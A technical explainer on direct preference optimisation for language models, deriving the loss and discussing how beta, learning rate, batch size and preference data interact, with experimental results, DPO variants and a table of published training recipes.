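# Configuring direct preference optimisation: learning rate, batch size and preference data

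## What does DPO do, and what has to be set before a run?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses to it, one labelled better (the *chosen* response) and the other worse (the *rejected* response). Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, using a loss hardly more complicated than that of logistic regression.

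*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced DPO as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the standard way to train on preferences. The paper reported good results "with almost no tuning of hyperparameters", the settings a developer fixes before training starts. But Nathan Lambert recalls in *Lecture 6* of his RLHF course that, after the paper came out in May 2023, it took until about the autumn for anyone to work out the right data and settings. The method then spread quickly among open models and is still in use. Lambert lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 among the 2025 models trained with DPO after supervised training, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 and Liquid AI's LFM2 among those trained with variants of it. He thinks DPO gives a solid model but not the best one, and that most labs have the engineering resources for methods that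 can produce better models.

### The stages before DPO, and the older route

A chat model normally goes through three stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. It can then continue almost any text, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model to raise the likelihood of example responses. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, write the SFT loss as the average of −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y after prompt x. These examples show the model only what to imitate. The third stage, preference training, adds information about which of two responses is better. Rafailov and colleagues point out that these comparisons are often easier to collect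 than expert demonstrations.

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained their models on 1.94 million SFT examples for two epochs, then on 258,622 preference pairs for one epoch.

Before DPO, preference training took two steps. Developers first sampled pairs of responses from the SFT model, asked people which they preferred, and trained a reward model on their answers. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts human preference. It is typically the SFT model with one extra layer that outputs the number. The second step was reinforcement learning, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The model in training wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and the updates made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model. The penalty matters because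 the reward model is only accurate on text similar to the responses it was trained on, and because the model can otherwise collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. This procedure takes a lot of compute, since several large models have to run side by side and one of them generates text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues also describe it as complex and often unstable.

DPO replaces both steps with one, with no separate reward model and no generation during training. The argument for why this should work takes about a page of algebra, which is worth going through because it shows where β comes from and leaves out several things that matter in practice.

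### Deriving the loss

The *policy*, π, is the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference model*, π_ref, is a frozen copy, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Rafailov and colleagues start from the same objective as RLHF. Given some reward r(x, y) and a set 𝒟 of prompts, find the policy that makes J(π) as large as possible, where

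$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\bigg[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\bigg].$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average of log(π/π_ref) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalises this movement.

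Since the KL term is itself an average over the policy's responses, both terms fit inside one expectation. Dividing by −β turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right].$$

This looks like another KL divergence, between the policy and the thing in the denominator. The denominator, however, is not a probability distribution, because it does not sum to one over all responses. Dividing it by its own sum repairs that. Call the sum Z(x):

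$$Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

Z(x) depends on the prompt, the reward and the reference model, but not on the policy, so it has no influence on which policy is best. What remains is a true KL divergence, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions coincide (Gibbs' inequality). The best policy is therefore

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

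DPO aims for a model that multiplies the reference model's probability of each response by a factor that grows with the response's reward. The factor grows faster when β is smaller. If one response has a reward 0.5 higher than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of e⁵, about 148, when β is 0.1, but by only 1.6 when β is 1.

As a recipe this is useless, since Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens there are more than 10⁵¹⁷ responses of 100 tokens alone. The useful move is to read the equation backwards and solve it for the reward:

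$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Any reward can be written as a log-ratio between its best policy and the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The subtitle of the paper by Rafailov and colleagues, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", refers to this.

Now the preferences come in. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, is a standard model of paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a score and that the probability of one item beating another depends only on the difference between the scores:

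$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95% chance. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same β log Z(x). This term, which nobody could compute, cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other.

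What is left is a difference between two log-ratios, the *margin*. With y_w for the chosen response and y_l for the rejected one,

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

Δ is how much more the policy favours the chosen response over the rejected one, in log-probability, than the reference model does. Under the Bradley–Terry model the probability of the observed label is σ(βΔ), and fitting the policy by maximum likelihood means minimising

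$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$$

averaged over the dataset. In code this comes to four lines in Lambert's version. Each pair needs four log-probabilities, two from the policy and two from the reference model. The reference model never changes, so its two can come from a single pass before training starts, which by Lambert's estimate cuts peak memory by about half.

Rafailov and colleagues prove that writing the reward as a log-ratio loses no generality. Two rewards that differ only by a prompt-dependent constant imply the same preferences and the same best policy, and every family of such rewards has one member of log-ratio form. The Bradley–Terry assumption is less secure. Pan and colleagues show that when the data do not follow it, DPO and RLHF may converge to very different policies. The derivation also leaves out learning rate, batch size and training length. It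 establishes where the minimum of the loss lies for a policy flexible enough to reach it, but a real run stops after a few hundred or a few thousand updates, usually well short of any minimum, and where it stops depends on those three settings.

### What an update does

Training changes the model's parameters θ in the direction that lowers the loss, so the gradient is the better guide to what a run does. For one pair it is

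$$\nabla_{\theta}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\,\beta\;\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\;\Big[\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_{\theta}\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\Big].$$

The bracket is the direction: raise the log-probability of the chosen response and lower that of the rejected one.

The factor σ(−βΔ) is a weight between 0 and 1. It is close to 1 when the policy has moved towards the rejected response, one half when Δ is zero, and close to 0 once the margin is large, so pairs the policy already orders correctly by a wide margin contribute almost nothing to training. (The main text of the original paper gives the correct formula, but the appendix swaps the two responses inside σ, which would put the most weight on those pairs.) Training can fail without this weight. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a baseline, unlikelihood training, that raises one log-probability and lowers the other without it. A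 log-probability can fall without limit, and nothing in that procedure stops it from being lowered further. On a task of summarising Reddit posts, the resulting model wrote a few words and then "when when when" to the end of the line.

The remaining factor is β. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) gives the slope of the loss with respect to the margin Δ as −βσ(−βΔ), which is exactly −β/2 for every pair at the start of training. β therefore scales the gradient as well as setting the strength of the tie to the reference model, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the learning rate.

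### One pair, with numbers

At the first update, the policy and the reference model are identical. Both log-ratios are zero, so Δ = 0. The loss is −log σ(0) = log 2 = 0.693 and the weight is 0.5, for any pair and any β. If the first logged loss of a DPO run is not 0.693, the run has a bug or its reference model differs from the starting policy.

Suppose that partway through training, the chosen response has a log-ratio of +2 and the rejected response has one of −8. The policy now gives the chosen response e² ≈ 7.4 times the probability that the reference model gives it, and the rejected response about one three-thousandth. These are probabilities of whole responses, so the change per token is much smaller. Over 200 tokens, a log-ratio of −8 averages −0.04 per token, which lowers each token's probability by about 4% on average. The margin between the two log-ratios is 2 − (−8) = 10.

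| β | Δ | Loss −log σ(βΔ) | Weight σ(−βΔ) | β × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.0500 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.0269 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.0050 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0.644 | 0.475 | 0.0048 |

With β = 0.1, the loss has more than halved and the pair's weight has fallen from 0.5 to 0.269, so the pair pushes the policy about half as hard as before. With β = 0.01, the same policy has a loss of 0.644 on the same pair, and someone watching the loss curve might think nothing had happened. The pair still has 95% of its starting weight, and the margin would have to reach 100 to bring the loss down to 0.313. A small β therefore allows the policy to move further, because the pair keeps pushing for longer. But each push is also about ten times weaker at the start, as the last column shows, so whether the policy does move further in a fixed number of updates depends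 on the learning rate. Loss values from runs with different β are therefore not comparable, as Kruzhilov stresses.

If the log-ratios were swapped, with −8 for the chosen response and +2 for the rejected one, the margin would be −10. At β = 0.1, the loss would be 1.313 and the weight would be 0.731, nearly three times the weight for the pair in the table.

If the log-ratios are instead −3 for the chosen response and −13 for the rejected one, the margin is still 10 and the loss and weight are unchanged, but the chosen response is now twenty times less likely than before training. The loss allows this because it depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. This drop in the chosen response's likelihood is called likelihood displacement. Lambert shows a DPO run on a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the log-probability of the chosen response can drift down even as the margin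 widens.

### What has to be decided

Some of the decisions concern the optimisation.

- The learning rate is the factor that sets the size of each parameter update.
- The schedule varies the learning rate over the run. Mahadik and colleagues use a common one, which raises the rate from zero to its peak during the first tenth of the updates (the warm-up) and then lowers it in a straight line.
- β is the coefficient that multiplies the margin in the loss.
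- The batch size is the number of preference pairs whose gradients the optimiser averages for one update, over all devices and accumulation steps. A GPU often has room for only one pair at a time, so it works through several in turn and accumulates their gradients. Eight GPUs, one pair each and 16 accumulation steps make a batch of 128.
- The number of passes over the data, or epochs, is how many times the run goes through the whole dataset. Together with the batch size it fixes the number of updates: one pass over 60,000 pairs in batches of 128 is 469 updates.
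- Full fine-tuning updates every parameter of the model, whereas low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and trains two thin matrices beside each selected weight matrix, whose product is added to it. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million.

Smaller choices include the optimiser, the cap on gradient size and the length at which responses are cut off. The reference model is also a choice, though most people use the SFT model.

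The other decisions concern the pairs.

- The prompts determine which tasks and topics the comparisons cover.
- The source of the responses is the model or person that wrote them. Responses sampled from the model in training, or from a recent copy of it, are on-policy data, and responses from anywhere else are off-policy.
- The raters decide which response counts as better. They may be people, a reward model or an LLM judge, which is a language model with a prompt that asks it to rate or compare responses. A developer can also do without raters and simply label the response of a stronger model as chosen and that of a weaker model as rejected (delta learning).

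The original experiments used more than one of these arrangements. To train a model to write positive film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues sampled four completions per prompt from their own SFT model, formed all six possible pairs and used a sentiment classifier to rate them. For dialogue, they used a public dataset of 170,000 conversations in which people had compared responses from an unidentified large model. No matching SFT model existed, so they first fine-tuned a base model on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the text it would score.

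### How people measure the result

A falling loss shows only that the policy separates the training pairs, so developers use benchmarks to test whether the model has improved. Mahadik and colleagues scored their runs on eleven widely used benchmarks. In four, an LLM judge compares open-ended responses, and the other seven are fixed tests that a program can score.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Score, as Mahadik and colleagues report it |
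|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 | Quality of responses to 805 instructions | Win probability against GPT-4's responses, corrected for length |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | Responses to difficult requests, drawn from crowdsourced data | Win rate against the model's own SFT checkpoint |
| MT-Bench | Conversation in eight categories, from role-play to coding | Win rate against the model's own SFT checkpoint |
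| Elo | Overall chat quality against a pool of other models | Rating fitted to wins and losses, 500 prompts per opponent |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, multiple choice | Accuracy on 1,172 questions |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science, multiple choice | Accuracy on 198 questions |
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | Exact match on 1,319 answers |
| HellaSwag | Common sense: choosing the plausible continuation of a text | Accuracy on 10,042 items |
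| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | Accuracy on 1,838 items |
| TruthfulQA | Preference for true answers over popular falsehoods | Accuracy on 817 questions |
| IFEval | Compliance with checkable instructions, such as a required format | Mean accuracy on 541 prompts |

Elo ratings also use the Bradley–Terry model, but fit it to whole models rather than single responses. In the best configuration that Mahadik and colleagues found, DPO raised the rating of a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model by 176 points. A lead of that size corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. Their worst configurations left the model rated below its SFT checkpoint.

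LLM judges tend to favour longer responses, so AlpacaEval 2 corrects for length. The order in which a judge sees two responses can also sway it. Mahadik and colleagues had Arena-Hard judged in both orders, but on MT-Bench the trained model's response always came first. That may shift the win rate against the SFT checkpoint, though it should matter less when comparing configurations. Win rates also depend on the baseline, so 60% against a model's own SFT checkpoint is not comparable to 60% against GPT-4.

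The fixed tests have a different weakness as a measure of DPO. In five of the seven (ARC-Challenge, GPQA, HellaSwag, PIQA and TruthfulQA), the model writes nothing, and the test software compares the probabilities that the model gives to the listed answers. A DPO run that changes the phrasing, format or length of a model's responses can leave these five scores almost unchanged, while scores on the judged benchmarks change considerably.

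## How do the learning rate and β act together?

A smaller β is usually understood to let the policy move further from the reference model. *β-DPO* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024), for instance, associates low values with aggressive updates and high values with conservative ones. This is right at the minimum of the loss. Suppose many raters compare the same two responses and 73% prefer the first. The loss is then lowest where σ(βΔ) = 0.73, which means βΔ = 1. The best margin Δ is 10 if β is 0.1, and 100 if β is 0.01.

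Preference datasets often contain only one comparison per prompt. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the margin Δ grows, so no margin is best. How far the policy moves then depends on how large the updates are and how soon they become negligible, and β affects both. The slope of the loss with respect to Δ is −βσ(−βΔ). The β inside the sigmoid determines how soon the pair's updates shrink as Δ grows, and the β in front scales the whole update, just as the learning rate does.

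Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes each parameter by the learning rate times the gradient, so the factor of β in the gradient also scales the step. At the first update, β = 0.01 with some learning rate gives exactly the same step as β = 0.1 with a tenth of that rate. A developer who lowers β to let the policy move further from the reference model therefore also lowers the effective learning rate. The Adam optimiser divides out most of the factor of β, and Kruzhilov thinks this is why developers rarely notice the effect.

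### An SGD sweep over β

To make the effect visible, Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a four-billion-parameter chat model, with SGD and LoRA on HelpSteer3, a public dataset of human preferences with about 36,000 training pairs. The learning rate was fixed at 2 × 10⁻⁴ and the batch size at 24, while β took four values spanning a twentyfold range, with five random seeds each. At the start of training, the average gradient was proportional to β to within about 2%.

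At the end of training, the KL divergence from the reference model was 0.04 per token at β = 0.0005, 0.35 at 0.001, 0.83 at 0.002 and 0.54 at 0.01. A value of 0.83 means the policy gives the tokens it writes, on (geometric) average, 2.3 times the probability the reference model gives them. At 0.04 the factor is 1.04. Under the usual interpretation of β, the run with the smallest β should have moved furthest from the reference model, but it hardly moved. In a finer grid of β values, the KL peaked at about 1.00 per token, between β = 0.0025 and 0.003.

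### Where a run stops

The peak follows from a simple model of a single pair. Assume that updates on the pair stop mattering once the slope of the loss falls below some tolerance τ. This tolerance stands in for everything that ends progress in a real run: noise in the gradients, the decay of the learning rate, the limited number of updates. The pair stops where

$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)=\tau .$$

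Since σ(−βΔ) = 1/(1 + e^{βΔ}), this is the same as e^{βΔ} = β/τ − 1, and so

$$\Delta^{*}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\!\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau}-1\right),\qquad \beta>2\tau .$$

The slope is steepest at the start, where it equals β/2. If β is no larger than 2τ, the slope starts within the tolerance and the pair's margin never grows. Above 2τ, increasing β makes the logarithm larger, because the slope stays above the tolerance for longer, but it also makes the factor 1/β smaller. The margin is greatest at β ≈ 4.6τ.

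Kruzhilov estimates τ at about 0.0006 for the HelpSteer3 runs. With that value, the formula gives no movement at β = 0.001, a margin of about 462 at 0.003, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. The table compares the formula's values with the runs' results at the epoch where each run did best on held-out pairs.

| β | Δ* from the formula, τ = 0.0006 | Measured mean margin | Measured KL per token |
|---|---|---|---|
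| 0.0005 | no movement | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | no movement | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.003 | 462 | 152 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.2 (one seed) | 29 | 15 | 0.02 |

The formula predicts the shape of the curve roughly correctly, but measured margins near the peak are only about a third of the predicted ones. This is unsurprising, because the formula describes one pair and the measurements average over 1,920 very different pairs. The policy also moved considerably in the run at β = 0.001, where the formula predicts no movement. Random variation between batches can move the policy even there, so it is better to treat the region below 2τ as one of very slow training. The position of the peak doesn't test the formula, because Kruzhilov estimated τ from that same peak. Fitting τ to the whole curve gives nearly the same value (0.00064), but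 this is still a check within one sweep.

The learning rate affects τ because a run stalls when its steps in the margin are too small to stand out from the noise, and the size of those steps is proportional to the learning rate. Doubling the learning rate should therefore halve τ, halve the β at which the policy moves furthest, and double the margin it reaches there. On HelpSteer3, the policy should move furthest near β = 0.0014 at a learning rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴. Nobody seems to have checked this directly. The fine grid covers one learning rate, and Kruzhilov's runs at a second rate include only three values of β, too few to show where the policy moves furthest. If the prediction holds, whether β is too small for SGD depends on the learning rate, and a search over one setting with the other fixed can miss the best combination.

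### Why loss values mislead

Because the loss depends on β and Δ only through their product, two runs can have the same loss and very different policies. Kruzhilov ran SGD on UltraFeedback twice, with β = 0.01 and a learning rate of 10⁻³, then with β = 0.02 and half that rate, so that the product of the two settings stayed the same. UltraFeedback is a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses from several models. After six epochs, averaged over four seeds, the validation losses were almost identical, at 0.5210 and 0.5219, but the KL divergences were 0.81 and 0.28 per token. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the run with β = 0.01 won 48.6% of comparisons and the run with β = 0.02 won 62.4%. (The judge was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so these figures are not comparable with scores from other judges.) The policy that had moved further performed worse, so the peak in the HelpSteer3 sweep, which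 is a peak in distance, should not be read as a peak in quality.

The stopping condition explains why the losses coincide. With the product of learning rate and β fixed, both runs stall at about the same βΔ, and therefore at about the same loss, but the run with half the β needs twice the margin to reach that point. The pattern recurred on HelpSteer3, where the KL divergences differed by a factor of about ten, and with a three-billion-parameter Ministral model. It was weaker on HH, Anthropic's dataset of conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. The validation losses there differed by up to 0.03, perhaps because the labels are noisy and both policies had moved far from their starting point.

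As a remedy, Kruzhilov proposes a rescaled loss, the *centred softplus*:

$$\mathcal{L}_{c}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}{2}=\frac{\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\log 2}{\beta}.$$

Subtracting a constant from the loss and dividing by β, which is positive, doesn't move the minimum. The slope loses its leading factor of β and becomes −σ(−βΔ), so it starts at −1/2 for every β. In the single-pair model, the stopping point becomes (1/β)·log((1 − τ)/τ), which always grows as β shrinks, so the usual reading is true again.

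The centred loss can be calculated from the ordinary logged loss by subtracting 0.693 and dividing by β, so monitoring it requires no change to the trainer. In the earlier example of a pair with a margin of 10, the losses of 0.313 (β = 0.1) and 0.644 (β = 0.01) become −3.8 and −4.9, which are close enough to recognise as the same policy. For small βΔ, the centred loss is close to −Δ/2, so it tracks the margin. A logged "reward margin" is usually βΔ, so it also has to be divided by β to give Δ.

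The centred loss does not produce a better model than standard DPO. With SGD, the two are equivalent if the developer multiplies the learning rate by β when using the centred loss. Eight pairs of runs on HelpSteer3 support this, though the sample is small. Length-controlled win rates were 54.7% and 55.5%, and there was no statistically significant difference on any benchmark. A developer who switches from standard DPO to the centred loss at β = 0.01 without converting the learning rate takes SGD steps a hundred times larger. At β = 0, the centred loss becomes −Δ/2, which has no lower bound and gives every pair the same weight however well the policy separates it. Kruzhilov found this version less stable than any run with a positive β and does not recommend it as a default.

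### What carries over to AdamW

Most DPO runs use AdamW, a version of Adam, and there the picture is different. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient and another of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second plus a tiny constant c, by default 10⁻⁸ in PyTorch. Write the gradient as βh, with m and v for the running averages of h and h², and η for the learning rate. The step is

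$$-\eta\,\frac{\beta\,m}{\beta\sqrt{v}+c}\;=\;-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+c/\beta}.$$

β disappears from the step unless c/β is comparable with √v. Kruzhilov estimates from training logs the β at which the constant halves the step. At the start of training it was about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ for Qwen3-4B on UltraFeedback and 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ for Mamba-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model of a different architecture, on HH. Both thresholds fell further as gradients grew. At β = 0.01, even the higher of them would shorten the step by only about 0.1%. Tight gradient clipping or a larger constant raises the thresholds, but they have a long way to go before they reach the values people use.

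The AdamW experiments also show this slowdown, but at values of β that no one would choose. On UltraFeedback, with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, runs with β at or below 10⁻⁶ kept a loss near 0.693 and a KL near zero for six epochs, while the run with β = 0.001 learned normally. The peak near 0.003 in the SGD sweep is evidence about the mechanism, but it is not a reason to avoid β = 0.01, or even 0.001, with AdamW.

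Within the usual range, a lower β still seems to make learning more aggressive. Kruzhilov trained Qwen3-4B on HelpSteer3 with Adam and the centred loss. Among the runs with positive β, the one with β = 0.002 learned most aggressively and the one with β = 0.015 was comparatively weak. Adam ignores a constant factor in the gradient, so the standard loss should have produced nearly the same updates. The order was reversed when the runs were measured by the standard loss, and the weak run at 0.015 had the lowest validation loss. All of these experiments trained LoRA adapters on models of at most four billion parameters, so applying the results to full fine-tuning of larger models is an extrapolation, though the algebra for Adam does not depend on model size.

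Adam cannot cancel the β inside the sigmoid, because it changes the weight of some pairs relative to others. Early in a run, every pair has a weight near one half, so β = 0.1 and β = 0.01 give almost the same AdamW updates. The updates differ once margins reach about 10, when pairs have lost much of their weight at β = 0.1 but not at β = 0.01. So β hardly matters in a short AdamW run with a low learning rate, because the margins stay smaller than that. With a higher learning rate or a longer run, β determines which pairs continue to affect the policy.

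### Methods that adjust β

A fixed β treats all pairs alike, and several methods aim to improve on this. Wu and colleagues first trained Pythia-1.4B, a small research model, on the original HH pairs, where the two responses are often close in quality. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered the model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses from 42% to 33%, with GPT-4 as judge. They then widened the quality gap within the pairs by replacing each rejected response with one from a small SFT model. With these new pairs, a larger β tended to help.

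Their method, β-DPO, therefore raises β for batches of easy pairs and lowers it for batches of close ones. It measures ease by the policy's own scaled margin, M = β₀Δ, where β₀ is the starting value, and sets

$$\beta_{\text{batch}}=\big[\,1+\alpha\,(\bar{M}_{\text{batch}}-M_0)\,\big]\,\beta_0 ,$$

with M₀ a running mean of M over past batches. If β₀ is 0.1, α is 0.5 and a batch averages 1 above the running mean, β rises to 0.15. β-DPO also drops a fifth of each batch, sampling the pairs to keep so that those with unusual margins are the likeliest to go. A developer has to choose α, the momentum of the running mean and the fraction of pairs to keep (0.8 by default), as well as β₀.

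On HH, the method raised Pythia-2.8B's win rate from 51.5% to 57.1%, while changing β without dropping pairs raised it to 55.2%. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the win rate of Llama-3-Instruct 8B from 40.4% to 43.4% and that of a 7B Mistral model from 21.0% to 23.6%. The method's inventors reported these results, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier.

Wu and colleagues' explanation is less well supported than their results. They raise β on easy pairs to make updates more cautious, but β also multiplies the gradient. Differentiating the gradient weight βσ(−βΔ) with respect to β shows that a larger β shrinks a pair's gradient only when βΔ exceeds about 1.28, which corresponds to 78% confidence in the correct order. Below that, raising β makes the update larger. Adam does not remove this effect, because its running averages change too slowly to follow a β that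 differs from one batch to the next.

Wu and colleagues also used the same formula to set a separate β for each pair, which worked badly. On a mixture with 40% wide-gap pairs, the win rate was 29.2% for ordinary DPO, 34.9% for the batch version and 16.8% for the per-pair version. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless argues for control at the pair level. It objects that the averages in β-DPO depend on the micro-batch size, the number of pairs a GPU processes at once, which ought to matter only for memory.

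ε-DPO estimates whether a slightly different β would separate each preference pair better. Training a second model to find out would take far too much compute, but the formula for the best policy lets us approximate the result without training one. Dividing β by 1 + ε multiplies every log-ratio to the reference model by 1 + ε, up to a constant. Moving the current model's logits (its raw scores for each possible next token) a fraction ε further from the reference model's logits therefore approximates the policy for β/(1 + ε). Moving them the same fraction closer approximates the policy for β/(1 − ε). ε-DPO then compares log π(y_w | x) − log π(y_l | x) under these two policies and the current one. If the difference grows with each decrease in β, the pair gets β/(1 + ε). If it grows with each increase, the pair gets β/(1 − ε). Otherwise β stays as it is. The average β over the batch becomes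 the starting value for the next update.

ε-DPO adds one setting, ε, and no further passes through either model. It needs the reference model's logits over the whole vocabulary, so the usual way to save memory, computing two log-probabilities per pair in advance, is not enough. Lee and colleagues trained Mistral and Llama 3 chat models on UltraFeedback and report better results than β-DPO and most other variants of DPO on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. This may not conflict with the failure of the per-pair version of β-DPO. In that version β grows in proportion to the margin, so an outlier gets an extreme value, whereas ε-DPO changes a pair's β by at most one small factor per update. These changes can still add up: with ε = 0.01, a hundred updates in which every pair lowers β would cut it to 37% of its initial value.

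Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, leave β fixed and adjust something else. Their starting point is SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model, divides each log-probability by the length of the response and requires the chosen response to win by a target amount γ. The new method, RMiPO, sets γ for each pair:

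$$\gamma=\gamma_{\min}+(\gamma_{\max}-\gamma_{\min})\,e^{-\max(0,\,\Delta_{\mathrm{pmi}})} .$$

Δ_pmi is the difference between the two responses in pointwise mutual information, log π(y | x) − log π(y), which measures how much more likely the prompt makes the response. A stock phrase that fits any prompt scores low. When the chosen response is clearly more specific to the prompt than the rejected one, γ falls towards its minimum and the pair soon stops contributing. Otherwise γ stays high and the pair keeps its weight for longer.

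Changing β can change where training settles. In the example with 73% agreement, the best margin moves from 10 to 100 as β falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The case for adjusting γ instead of β rests partly on the contrary claim that β only rescales gradients and sharpens the sigmoid. The practical motivation is stronger. When Liao and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with DPO at several values of β, only 0.01 did reasonably well on MT-Bench, and some of the others left the model below its SFT starting point. They report that RMiPO beats existing methods on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench and cuts training cost by 15 to 20%. Much of that saving probably comes from having no reference model, since they attribute a saving of about 20% in SimPO to the same cause. RMiPO requires the developer to choose β, γ_min and γ_max, one more setting than in SimPO.

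The most elaborate scheme fixes its adjustments before the final run begins. In *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) divide the β-weighted margin by a number between 1/2 and 2 that a small network predicts from the prompt, so each prompt in effect has its own β. To fit the network, they first train five pilot policies, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure how well each pilot separates the two responses in pairs it has not seen. Prompts on which the pilots do this poorly tend to get a larger divisor. The divisor also divides the gradient, so these prompts start with less influence on the policy, and Adam preserves that difference within a batch.

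The method also requires a larger margin for stronger preferences, so it needs labels that record how strongly the rater preferred one response. It adds a coefficient for the margin, a penalty that keeps the divisors near 1, and five extra training runs. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the best version won 21.6% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, against 16.4% for DPO. That version also divides log-probabilities by response length, so the gain of about five points is not due to the per-prompt β alone.

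## Which learning rates have worked, and what happens when the rate is wrong?

With AdamW, the size of the first updates depends almost entirely on the learning rate, because β has almost no effect on it. Most published DPO learning rates for full fine-tuning are between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, often 20 to 40 times lower than the rate the same developers used for SFT. LoRA runs usually use higher rates.

### Published recipes

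Many of the best-documented recipes come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training settings. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) covers Tülu 2, an early family of the institute's chat models, and *Tulu 3* (2024) covers its successor. *OLMo* (2024), *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) and *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describe models that the institute also pretrained. Two other papers describe models trained for research purposes. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the effects of raising and lowering likelihoods, and *WildTrace* (2026) tests methods for detecting training data.

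The rows from 2023 and 2024 are history. Dashes mark gaps.

| Source | Model and year | Learning rate | Optimiser and schedule | β | Batch size | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues | Up to 6B, 2023 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | RMSprop, 150 warm-up steps | 0.1 | 64 | – | Standard |
| *Camels in a Changing Climate* | Tülu 2, up to 70B, 2023 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10% warm-up | 0.1 | 32 | 3 | Standard |
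| *OLMo* | OLMo 7B, 2024 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Linear, 10% warm-up | 0.1 | – | 3 | Standard |
| *Tulu 3* | Tülu 3 8B, 2024 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | Linear, 10% warm-up | 5 | 128 | 1 | Length-normalised |
| *Tulu 3* | Tülu 3 70B, 2024 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | Linear, 10% warm-up | 5 | 128 | 1 | Length-normalised |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Instruct, 2025 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | – | 5 | 128 | – | Length-normalised |
| Ettinger and colleagues | Olmo 3 7B Think, 2025 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | – | 5 | 128 | – | Length-normalised |
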